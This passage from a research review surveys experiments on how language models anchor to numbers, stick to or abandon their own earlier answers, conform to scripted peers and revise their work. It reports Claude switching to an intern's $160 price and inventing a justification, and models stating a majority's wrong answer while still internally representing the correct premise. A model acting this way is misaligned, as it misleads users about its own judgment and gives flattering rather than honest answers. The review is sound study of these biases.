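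Owusu and colleagues tested the effect in two versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. Before each question, they added a sentence about a slot machine that included a number. In the control condition, a string of Xs of the same length replaced the number, so the sentence alone could not explain a difference between conditions. Anchors shifted all four models' expected answers in the predicted direction, by 2% to 20% of the range of options.

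They then ranked the connections between the model's internal components by how much they contributed to the effect. To check the ranking, they ran the model on the control prompt but replaced the values of all but the top-ranked connections with those from the anchored run. If the model still behaved as it did without the anchor, the top-ranked connections accounted for the effect. In the base version of Qwen, the top 5% of connections recovered about 92% of the difference that low anchors made, compared with only 41% in the version of Llama trained to follow instructions.

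High and low anchors shared about two thirds of their top connections, and a ranking made with one kind worked almost as well for the other. A fix for high anchors might help with low ones too. But it might stop working after further training. When Owusu and colleagues applied the instruction-trained Qwen's ranking to the base version, the 92% fell to 29%. The important connections were also in later layers in Qwen than in Llama, so Huang and colleagues' finding that anchors act early may not apply to other models.

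The anchor was one of the nine options, so some of the effect may be a tendency to pick a number that has just appeared. It is also unclear whether the same connections matter when a model writes an estimate instead of choosing from a list, or when the model produced the earlier number itself.

### From an irrelevant number to one's own answer

A model that ignores a number from a slot machine may still stick to its own mistaken estimate, because that estimate is of the quantity in question, draws on what the model knows and often comes with an argument. Confidence could have opposite effects in the two situations, since a model that is sure of its answer has more reason to keep it and less reason to follow an outside number.

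*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) found that models were less overconfident in their own answers when the prompt presented those answers as the user's input. This improved the match between the models' confidence and their accuracy by up to 26%. An experiment that uses a number from a slot machine can't detect this effect, because the model has no reason to treat the number as its own.

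## Experiments that show or hide a model's own earlier answer

Researchers test how much a model's own earlier answer influences it by including the answer in the conversation in some runs and leaving it out in others. Normally the model has no other record of what it chose. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten options. No secret choice existed, and the models' later answers were spread across all ten options. When the researchers sampled a choice and added it to the conversation, the models' later preferences followed it in about 99% of cases.

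### One question, asked twice

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London ran the most thorough experiment of this kind. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. A typical question asked for the latitude of Ban Pa Sak, a town in Thailand, and offered 16.8 and 25.3 as options. They set the wrong option 50% above or below the true latitude so that the model would be right about three quarters of the time.

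After Gemma answered, the researchers recorded the probability it had assigned to its choice, rescaled to match how often such choices were correct. This let them measure the model's confidence without mentioning confidence in the conversation.

They then asked the question again in a new prompt, which either showed Gemma's earlier answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also described another language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, and gave its answer, which agreed with Gemma's, opposed it or was also replaced with "xx". The researchers invented this adviser and its answers. Gemma then gave a final answer. Two ways of displaying the earlier answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy make 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

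Gemma changed 13.1% of its earlier answers when they were shown to it and 32.5% when they were hidden. When it received opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% with the answers shown and 85.0% with them hidden.

When Gemma could see its earlier answer, it never changed that answer unless the advice opposed it. When the answer was hidden and there was no advice, the averages imply that Gemma changed about 12% of its answers.

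Seeing its own earlier answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer was not new evidence. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias.

They repeated the experiment on other models, using harder questions for the OpenAI models so that their accuracy was similar to Gemma's:

| Answers changed under opposing advice | Earlier answer hidden | Earlier answer shown |
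|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o is the exception. Without advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and only 0.7% when it could see them, so seeing its own answer influenced it. That influence nearly disappeared when an adviser disagreed. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it, so its results are weak evidence about either effect.

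### What an ideal judge would have done

Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate how confident the model should have been after hearing the advice. If p is its first confidence in its answer and q is the adviser's stated accuracy, then after opposing advice

ideal confidence = p × (1 − q) ÷ [p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q]

Suppose the model is choosing between two options and is 80% sure of its answer, but an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. It should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own initial confidence.

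When its answer was hidden, Gemma switched much too readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal judge switches below a confidence of | Gemma usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The 50% row is the hardest to defend, because Gemma gave up answers it was 70% sure of for advice that the prompt described as no better than chance. Its behaviour also changed abruptly around these thresholds, from nearly always switching below them to mostly keeping its answer above them.

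The next table gives the average difference between a model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal. Positive numbers mean too much confidence and negative numbers too little.

| | Gemma 3 12B, hidden | Gemma 3 12B, shown | GPT-4o, hidden | GPT-4o, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.00 | +0.21 | −0.15 | +0.14 |
| Agreeing advice | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Opposing advice | −0.30 | +0.09 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

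When Gemma could not see its earlier answer and received no advice, its confidence was almost exactly right. With the answer still hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence by far too much. When Gemma could see its answer, its overconfidence in that answer and its overreaction to the opposing advice largely cancelled out, leaving its final confidence only 0.09 too high.

Gemma still overreacted to opposing advice when it could see its earlier answer. After subtracting the boost from seeing that answer, Kumaran and colleagues estimate that the advice moved Gemma about twice as far as it should have, compared with 2.6 times as far when the answer was hidden. In GPT-4o, the errors hardly offset each other under opposing advice, and hiding the answer left the model underconfident even without any advice.

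Agreeing advice moved Gemma only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. Kumaran and colleagues conclude from this that models are oversensitive to contradiction in particular. Part of the asymmetry arises because a confidence of 0.8 can fall by 0.8 but rise by only 0.2. Their interpretation also has a problem when the model's own answer is hidden, because nothing in the prompt then shows that the adviser disagrees with it. The model follows the one answer it is shown too readily, which looks more like a tendency to follow whatever answer is visible than sensitivity to contradiction.

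These results don't show whether hiding a model's earlier answer makes its final answer more accurate. The opposing adviser always contradicted Gemma, which was right about three quarters of the time, so the adviser was right only about a quarter of the time, regardless of the reliability stated in the prompt. Testing the effect on accuracy would require advice that is as reliable as the prompt states. A change in behaviour also doesn't necessarily improve results. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), deleting the record of earlier revisions greatly changed what models did next but improved their final success much less reliably.

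How researchers measure confidence also matters. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the probabilities behind a model's answer reflect whether it is correct, while the confidence the model states in words reflects how ready it is to commit to the answer. The latitude experiment used the probabilities. If researchers instead ask a model how sure it is, they may be measuring the same commitment they are trying to explain.

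### Copying, context and ownership

When Gemma kept its earlier answer, it was not just copying it without considering the question again. To test for copying, Kumaran and colleagues used a task that Gemma always gets right, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers, but only 8.8% of its own correct ones.

Gemma left an obvious mistake in place about a quarter of the time, although the advice may have encouraged this in some runs. The task was so easy that the test does not show how strongly a planted answer would influence Gemma on a question it was unsure about, which is the case that matters most for anchoring.

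Another possibility is that models give more weight to what is in the conversation than to what they learned in training. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in the conversation too. The bias remained, with Gemma changing 17.2% of its answers when they were shown and 33.2% when they were hidden.

In a further test, the prompt said that the earlier answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma changed 33.2% of answers when they were shown and 31.3% when they were hidden, and the bias was gone. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency rather than ordinary anchoring. Sanz-Guerrero's results with answers relabelled as the user's also support this explanation.

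However, the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which the original prompt had not said about Gemma's own answers. That alone could be reason enough to disregard an answer, regardless of which model gave it.

A newer experiment found no such effect of ownership. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on four-option exam questions. The model first wrote a few sentences of reasoning and an answer. Ni then showed it this text again, either as its own previous turn or as another participant's solution, followed by a note that recommended a wrong option. With either attribution, correct text removed most of the effect of a note that gave no argument and about half the effect of a note with a persuasive false argument.

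The two results may be compatible, because Gemma saw only a letter and Qwen saw an argument. A model can check an argument regardless of who wrote it, but it can judge a bare letter only by its source. According to Ni, Huang (2026) found that planting a correct derivation protected a right answer, while planting a bare value did not. But the Gemma and Qwen experiments also used different models, questions and prompts, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, reasoning models keep their first answers in large part because of the arguments they wrote for them.

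### Three peers who agree on a wrong answer

The latitude experiment used a single adviser. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026; a different Ni) confronted models with a unanimous majority, as the psychologist Solomon Asch did with people in the 1950s. The model first completed a statement such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", for which the right answer is Madrid. Three scripted agents then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and a moderator asked the model to complete the statement again. Ni and Zou used only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own, which left 476 to 668 questions per model.

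In the main runs, the model could see its earlier answer. In the hidden condition, the words "(answer submitted)" replaced it. In the absent condition, the model gave its only answer after hearing the others.

| Share giving in to the majority | Answer visible | Answer hidden | No earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
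| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Hiding the model's own earlier answer changed Qwen3.5-4B from the most independent of the four models to the most compliant. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma also complied more often, which is consistent with the latitude experiment.

Llama did the opposite, adopting the peers' answer most often when its own different answer was visible. Ni and Zou don't explain this. Llama was the only model they tested in a chat format, with the peers' statements in the user's message. The model may treat a user who contradicts its answer and repeats the question as correcting a mistake. Nobody has tested that explanation, but if it is right, the format of a conversation can determine whether showing a model its earlier answer makes it more or less likely to change that answer.

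This comparison is exploratory. Ni and Zou preregistered their main hypotheses but not this one, and they give no confidence intervals for these percentages. However, the visible and hidden runs used the same questions and differed only in the text of the model's earlier turn, and a jump from 8% to 89% over hundreds of questions is far too large to be chance. Gemma's increase from 25% to 36% deserves more caution. The column with no earlier answer does too, because those prompts also differed in structure and wording.

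### When the first answer is wrong

All of Ni and Zou's models started with the right answer, so changing it in response to other people's opinions was always a mistake. Shielding a model from those opinions only helps if the model is right, and the experiment couldn't measure how much it harms a model that is wrong.

Ni measured that downside on questions that Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly only some of the time. When the model's first answer was wrong and it did not see that answer again, it switched to the correct answer in 80% of cases after a bare note named the right option. When it saw its wrong reasoning and answer before the note, it did so in only 23% of cases. Seeing its earlier text therefore made the model harder to correct as well as harder to mislead.

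These percentages include some answers that would have changed without any note. Part of the difference may come from the wording of the prompts, since only those with an earlier text ended by asking the model whether to keep or change its answer. Still, the fall from 80% to 23% is large, and it is common for somebody to point out the right answer after a model makes a mistake.

Whether a visible first answer helps therefore depends on how often that answer is right and how good the advice is. Suppose, as an invented example, that seeing its answer saves a model from 40% of bad advice but makes it reject 50% of good advice. If the model is right on 80 questions out of 100 and always receives an opposing opinion, it keeps 32 correct answers it would have lost and misses 10 corrections. If it is right on only 40, it keeps 16 correct answers and misses 30 corrections. The bias helps the more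 accurate model and harms the less accurate one, and discounting advice can help or harm people in the same way.

### What remains after a model gives in

Ni and Zou mainly wanted to know whether a model that adopts the majority's answer has also changed the answer it reaches internally, or only the one it states. For example, to name Madrid as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. Nobody in the conversation mentioned Spain, so any sign of it inside the model must come from the model's own processing of the question.

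They looked for traces of the original premise, here Spain, with the Jacobian lens, which translates the state of a model's intermediate layers into words the model is disposed to produce. They measured how often the premise was among the 100 highest-ranked words or word pieces, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated premise. A score of 0 means no trace beyond chance, and 1 is the maximum.

After giving in, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.85 with its earlier answer shown and 0.43 with it hidden. Hiding the answer raised the score from 0.22 to 0.29 for Qwen3.6-27B, from 0.24 to 0.37 for Gemma, and from 0.03 to 0.25 for Llama, so even Llama then showed clear traces of the original premise. These tests were registered in advance, unlike the comparison of how often models gave in.

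The hidden condition is more informative here. The model could not have taken Spain from its earlier answer, so it must have worked it out again from the question while stating a different capital. In those cases the model conformed even though its knowledge was intact. A study of the final answers alone would have counted the model as persuaded.

Ni and Zou caution that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. They also strengthened the internal signal for the original premise. This brought back the original answer in 41% of attempts in one Qwen model and 19% in the other, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated premise. It had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. They chose the best-performing strength after seeing the results, and the difference for the larger Qwen model is within the margin of error, so there is good evidence in only one model that the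 original premise still affects the answer.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because the scores can show that the original premise has survived but not that a model has abandoned it. When a coordinator simply ordered the models to give a particular answer, three of the four showed almost no trace of the premise, although an order gives a model no reason to change its mind.

### The same suggestion before and after the model commits itself

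In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef changed the order of events in a pricing experiment. They asked two smaller commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to set the launch price of a premium T-shirt. Both authors are at McGill University, but the paper appears on the website of CRA, a consulting firm, and companies sell pricing advice of this kind.

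The prompt gave the costs, the target margin and the price ranges of competing products. Without a suggestion, Claude's average price was $63.71 and GPT's was $56.97. In one design, the prompt also said that somebody, from an intern to the consultancy McKinsey, had suggested another price. In the other, the model first recommended a price of its own, and the user asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" The user then gave the same suggestion and, if the model did not adopt it, repeated it more forcefully up to four more times.

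| Share recommending exactly the suggested price | Claude: before answering | Claude: after one challenge | Claude: after up to five | GPT: before answering | GPT: after one challenge | GPT: after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low ($30 for Claude, $26 for GPT) | 2.9% | 83.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Low ($52, $47) | 23.2% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 4.9% | 25.9% | 68.9% |
| High ($78, $70) | 14.8% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 7.0% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
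| Very high ($100, $90) | 0.1% | 63.6% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| $160 | 0.0% | 12.6% | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the suggested price came first, both models moved part of the way towards it. The anchoring index, calculated from average prices under the low and high suggestions, was about 0.45 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT. When Claude had already committed to a price and was then challenged, it nearly always adopted the suggested price, which gives an index of about 1.

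In one conversation, Claude recommended $48 as a competitive price for a premium basic shirt. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to $160 and justified the new price by saying the shirt belonged in the luxury range. Someone who read only the final answer would have taken it for independent analysis.

This looks like the opposite of a choice-supportive bias, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having answered. The later suggestion came with a question that cast doubt on the model's answer, while the earlier one came with a neutral "please also note". Cohen and Hage-Youssef had no condition that hid the model's first price but kept the sceptical question. Claude might have given in at least as often without seeing its price. The experiment does show that a visible answer with a justification did very little to stop Claude from giving in to one sceptical question.

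The conclusion that a later suggestion has more influence is less secure for GPT, because the table counts only exact matches. When the high suggestion came first, GPT rarely matched it exactly, but 85.2% of its prices were within $2 of it. When the suggestion came after GPT's first answer, only about a third of its prices matched it after one challenge. If near matches are counted, GPT may have moved at least as far towards the suggestion when it saw it before answering.

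Claude also usually responded to the more extreme suggestions by either adopting the suggested price or staying within $2 of its own. Gemma similarly switched abruptly around a confidence threshold. Insufficient adjustment would instead produce prices spread between the two figures. Both patterns can produce the same average, since a model that adopts the suggestion half the time and otherwise keeps its own price has the same average as one that always moves halfway. Studies of revision should therefore report the distribution of answers as well as an index.

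### Effects on other questions

A model's earlier answer can also influence its answers to different questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, planted a "Yes" or a "No" as the model's own answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked another question about chess. The two conversations differed only in the planted word, so that word must have caused any difference in the second answer. Armstrong did this with 22 open models and 3,600 pairs of questions.

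The planted word changed the probability of a "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. The direction of the change also varied by model, with an earlier "Yes" making a later "Yes" more likely in 12% to 100% of the pairs.

A shift in the opposite direction can be sensible, since a model that has called chess a sport may have good reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But logic can't explain all of the variation. With identical questions, one model shifted in the same direction on 12% of pairs when prompted to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and on 81% when prompted to be a helpful assistant.

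Armstrong also found that the effect depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity in each model. Removing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect, whereas removing a random one left most of it. So the influence of an earlier answer has a fairly simple internal basis, but how later processing uses it depends on the model's size, its training and the prompt. This weakens the case that models have a general drive for self-consistency, although Armstrong used short yes-or-no questions and never asked the models to reconsider.

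### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the latitude experiment on the leading models of 2026. Ni's experiment is the closest, but it tested one open model of moderate size with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. The largest model in Ni and Zou's study also had 27 billion parameters, and the pricing experiment used the smaller models in their families.

Measuring a model's confidence is part of the difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues could not compare o1-preview with an ideal judge because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities they needed. Counting how often a model changes its answer only requires editing its earlier turn, so that half of the experiment would be easy to repeat wherever developers can still make such edits.

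The older results may not apply to newer models. Ni cites work by Kumar and Chopra (2026) in which a note from a supposedly verified source overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A model that rarely yields to such a note has little need for the protection of seeing its earlier answer, but seeing it could still make the model harder to correct.

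## Measurements of models revising their own work over several rounds

If first answers act as anchors, a model that repeatedly criticises and redrafts its own work should change too little. Some of the measurements fit that expectation, but they also show that when models change their answers, they often replace right ones with wrong ones, which anchoring doesn't explain.

### Self-Refine and its critics

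*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had several OpenAI models draft an answer, then write feedback on it and redraft it for up to four rounds. The prompt for each redraft contained all earlier drafts and feedback.

The gains from revision were large where quality depended on style or on meeting a list of requirements. In conversation, GPT-4's revised replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first replies. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, revision raised its score from 15% to 45%. On school maths problems, revision raised its accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

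Madaan and colleagues trace this difference to the feedback. On the maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points. A missing concept in a finished sentence is much easier to spot than a wrong step in a plausible calculation. Feedback also mattered on a task that involved rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment, where ChatGPT scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and zero when it revised without feedback.

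Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), who are not the group behind SynAnchors, found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that earlier successes at self-correction in reasoning had depended on the answer key. Researchers had used the key to stop revision as soon as an answer was right, so a right answer could never turn wrong. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of revision and was 41.8% after two. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell less, from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds.

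The wording of the revision prompt also mattered. Llama-2 initially scored 62% on school maths. One round of revision lowered its score to 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, which suggests that there are some, but only to 58% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain.

Huang and colleagues also challenged one of the large gains in *Self-Refine*. In the task with up to 30 concepts, they concluded that revision had helped because the feedback prompt explained the requirements better than the original prompt did. When they repeated the test with the original prompt, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirements in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

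Xu and colleagues (2024) found that models also increasingly overrated their own refined text. A loop that runs until the model rates its text highly enough could therefore stop because the ratings rose, even if the text had not improved.

### How often right answers turn wrong

Two rates determine whether a round of revision helps:

change in accuracy = share wrong at first × how often revision repairs a wrong answer − share right at first × how often revision spoils a right answer

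Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, counted both kinds of change for four models on five tasks: combining four numbers to make 24, sorting words, finding checkmate in one move, and the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, a maths competition. The table averages their results over the five tasks after one plain request to revise.

| | Right at first | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoilt |
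|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.2% | 4.9% | 12.3% | 7% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 33.7% | 5.4% | 9.6% | 8% | 28% |
| o3-mini | 72.9% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 19% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.6% | 4.7% | 10.5% | 15% | 15% |

The third and fourth columns are shares of all questions. The last two are shares of the answers that were wrong or right at first.

Revision made no difference to whether the answer was right on 83% to 89% of questions. On the rest, all four models lost more right answers than they gained. DeepSeek-R1 corrected wrong answers and changed right ones to wrong at the same rate, but it lost accuracy because it started with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. The more accurate a model is, the better it has to be at recognizing which answers to keep. GPT-4o-mini was about six times as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one, so it would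 have done better if it had kept more of its first answers.

These averages are rough. Each AIME paper has only 30 questions, and some of the losses may come from formatting. When models checked their work against a list of questions, o3-mini's score on the number puzzle fell from 86.7% to zero, which probably did not reflect a loss of arithmetic ability. All four models also date from 2024 or early 2025.

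Wan and colleagues proposed a method in which the model, before revising, writes an abstract description of the task that lists its variables, constraints and problem type. The model then solves the problem using that description. With this method, GPT-4o-mini changed 28.1% of all answers from wrong to right and 4.1% from right to wrong. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 10.0% and 6.8%. The improvement is large for GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, but the objection to *Self-Refine* also applies here. A model that wrote such a description before its first attempt might have had less to revise.

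### Open-ended and multiple-choice answers

A model that writes its answer freely can revise it in more ways than a model that picks from a list. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) compared the two by asking the same questions in both forms. One set of questions was about what an ambiguous pronoun referred to, and the other tested common misconceptions. Six models, the largest of which was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, each revised their answers five times with their earlier answers in the conversation.

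Rahmani and colleagues found that open-ended answers changed often, with helpful changes early on and more harmful ones in later rounds. Multiple-choice answers seldom changed, which protected right answers but tended to leave wrong ones uncorrected. For example, when asked which church all Mexicans belong to, Llama-3.1-8B first wrongly named the Roman Catholic Church. It corrected its open-ended answer at the first revision. In the multiple-choice version, it switched to another wrong option, kept it for four rounds and chose the right one only at the fifth.

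All this movement had little effect on accuracy. The next table averages their figures over the six models and three ways of prompting them.

| Accuracy | Before revision | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, open-ended | 21.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Pronouns, multiple-choice | 36.3% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| Misconceptions, open-ended | 73.5% | 71.3% | 71.7% |
| Misconceptions, multiple-choice | 57.0% | 59.5% | 61.1% |

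Rahmani and colleagues describe rapid early gains for open-ended answers, but these averages rose by one point on one question set and fell by two on the other. Only multiple-choice answers about misconceptions improved steadily. With roughly 100 questions in each set, differences of a point or two are very weak evidence of a real change.

They attribute the persistence of wrong multiple-choice answers to "logit inertia", meaning that the option a model first prefers keeps a high probability. This describes the pattern but doesn't explain it, since the first answer may have anchored the later ones or the model may have relied on the same mistaken knowledge each time. The experiment always left earlier answers in view, so it can't distinguish these explanations. Some of the apparent changes in open-ended answers may also be grading noise, because other language models judged whether those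 answers were right.

### The Martingale Score

Counting right and wrong answers requires an answer key and misses changes in confidence. The Martingale Score of He and colleagues avoids both limits. It tests the martingale property by fitting a line through many questions:

Δb = β₁ × b_prior + β₀ + ε

Here b_prior is the belief at the start, Δb is the change that follows, β₀ is a constant and ε is whatever the line fails to predict. The score M is the least-squares estimate of the slope β₁:

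M = Σ(Δbᵢ − average Δb)(b_priorᵢ − average b_prior) ÷ Σ(b_priorᵢ − average b_prior)²

He and colleagues used questions from three domains. The forecasting questions came from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket, and the questions about disputed opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views. In the third domain, models read a paper's abstract and reviews and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept it.

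The six models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. They reasoned step by step without looking anything up. The system prompt was either blank, an instruction to consider that the model might be wrong, or an instruction to argue only for the model's existing belief. He and colleagues also scored debates between two copies of a model.

For step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, which indicates belief entrenchment. These are the averages over the six models:

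| | No system prompt | Told it might be wrong | Told to argue only for its belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| Disputed opinions | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

The scores are small, but each covers only one step of reasoning. A score of M means that one step multiplies the gap between two starting beliefs by 1 + M. With a score of 0.10, beliefs of 40% and 60% start 20 points apart and are 22 points apart after one step. If every step follows the same pattern, they are about 52 points apart after ten.

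Telling a model that it might be wrong reduced the drift in forecasting but made almost no difference in the other two domains. Models drifted most in those two domains, where users also find answers hardest to check. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models built mainly for extended reasoning, drifted significantly less than the others.

The slope of −0.002 is odd, because an instruction to argue one side should not make a model less entrenched. It may come from a limit of the method. Suppose one-sided arguments raise the model's estimate of every paper's chance of acceptance to 95%. A paper that started at 60% gains 35 points and one that started at 80% gains only 15, so the slope is negative even though the model has become nearly certain about both.

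Some failures can also produce a low score. A model that never changes its beliefs scores zero. A model that raises every belief by ten points also scores zero, even though its changes are predictable, because the constant β₀ absorbs the shift.

### Whose beliefs the score measures

To measure the models' beliefs, He and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, read the reasoning and assign a probability after each step. They did not use the models' own confidence figures because these are often unreliable. They prompted the judge to give its own assessment as an independent observer. The score therefore measures how the reasoning changes the judge's estimate, which persuasive reasoning could shift even if the model that wrote it was never uncertain.

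The judge also receives the whole chain at once, with an instruction to base each rating only on the steps up to that point, which may be hard to do. Suppose a model always starts at 50% and its reasoning takes it to 80% or 20% with equal probability, which is consistent with rational updating. A judge that has seen the ending might rate the start at 53% when the chain ends at 80% and at 47% when it ends at 20%. The starting beliefs would then appear to predict the changes, and the score would be positive without any entrenchment. Random errors in the ratings lower the score, because a start rated too high makes the rise that follows look too small. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

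He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three other models and two people, and found correlations from 0.72 to 0.88. This is decent agreement about how strong a belief is, but the score depends on small changes between steps, and two judges can agree on a belief's strength while disagreeing about which way it just moved. A simple check would be to rate each step in a separate request, with the later steps removed.

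### Entrenchment and accuracy

He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In forecasting, combinations of model and prompt with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those with a Martingale Score around 0.04 did worse. In paper review, they found no such link between Martingale Score and accuracy, which they attributed to noise in the conferences' decisions.

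They conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy. The link is suggestive, but it rests on few data points because each one is a combination of model and prompt. Some of the prompts also told the model to argue one side. Poor reasoning might cause both the drift and the bad forecasts, though they controlled for the choice of model and prompt, which helps. Their results also show that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so a model can become more entrenched and more accurate at once.

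Drifting further towards an initial leaning could make forecasts more accurate if the first ones were too cautious. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a mechanical version of this drift on forecasts by GPT-5.1. It used a formula that pushes every probability away from 50%, so that 70% becomes about 81% and 30% becomes about 19%. This made the forecasts less accurate, worsening their Brier score by 1.7%.

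### Revisions that improved forecasts

In their main experiment, Yuan and colleagues gave the reviser more information. GPT-5.1 first searched the web and made a forecast for each question. They then generated about six related questions for each one, such as its opposite or a stricter version of it, and GPT-5.1 researched and forecast those too. A smaller model, trained on past questions with known outcomes, read the whole group of questions, forecasts and reasoning, and gave new forecasts. Yuan and colleagues tested this method on 1,587 questions and then removed one component at a time.

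| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Trained reviser | −9.3% |
| Trained reviser without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% |
| Trained reviser without the training goal of consistency | −9.7% |
| Trained reviser with ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% |
| GPT-5.1 as reviser, with the reasoning | −5.8% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent, without the reasoning | +4.0% |
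| Plain average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% |

Yuan and colleagues tried to make forecasts consistent, but consistency did not measurably improve accuracy. Their example suggests why. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The larger margin can't be more likely than the smaller one, so at least one forecast is wrong, but this rule doesn't show which. Given only the numbers and the rules, GPT-5.1 produced perfectly consistent forecasts that were less accurate than the originals. Its revisions were more accurate than the originals when it could read the reasoning behind each forecast and was not told to make the forecasts consistent.

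That reasoning contains new information, because each run had searched the web separately and may have found different things. A model rereading its only draft has no comparable source of information. Averaging ten runs without a reviser gives much of the same benefit, and the average's Brier score was not significantly different from the trained reviser's (p = 0.21).

Yuan and colleagues deliberately anchored the reviser to the first forecast, using about a third of the training objective to penalise moving away from it. This is reasonable if first forecasts are good and the reviser's training data are noisy, since anchoring is a bias only when it gives the first forecast more weight than its accuracy justifies. None of their comparisons removed the penalty, so we don't know whether it helped.

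*The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026), from the commercial forecasting company FutureSearch, reports smaller gains from a similar idea. It describes a reviewing model that groups related questions, settles on one view of the factors they share and revises the forecasts that don't fit. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. Both numbers are mathematically possible, but together they imply that Austria would nearly always be the target. A sensible revision would raise the first number a little and lower the second a lot.

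FutureSearch tested this on 1,430 questions with known answers, using nine agents that could search only a frozen copy of the web. The reviewer worked through the questions in date order, so it never saw a forecast from a later date. Brier scores improved for all nine agents, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. The agents with the least consistent forecasts improved the most. Most questions had no related questions, so the reviewer left their forecasts unchanged. The forecasts that the reviewer changed improved by an average of 0.0048.

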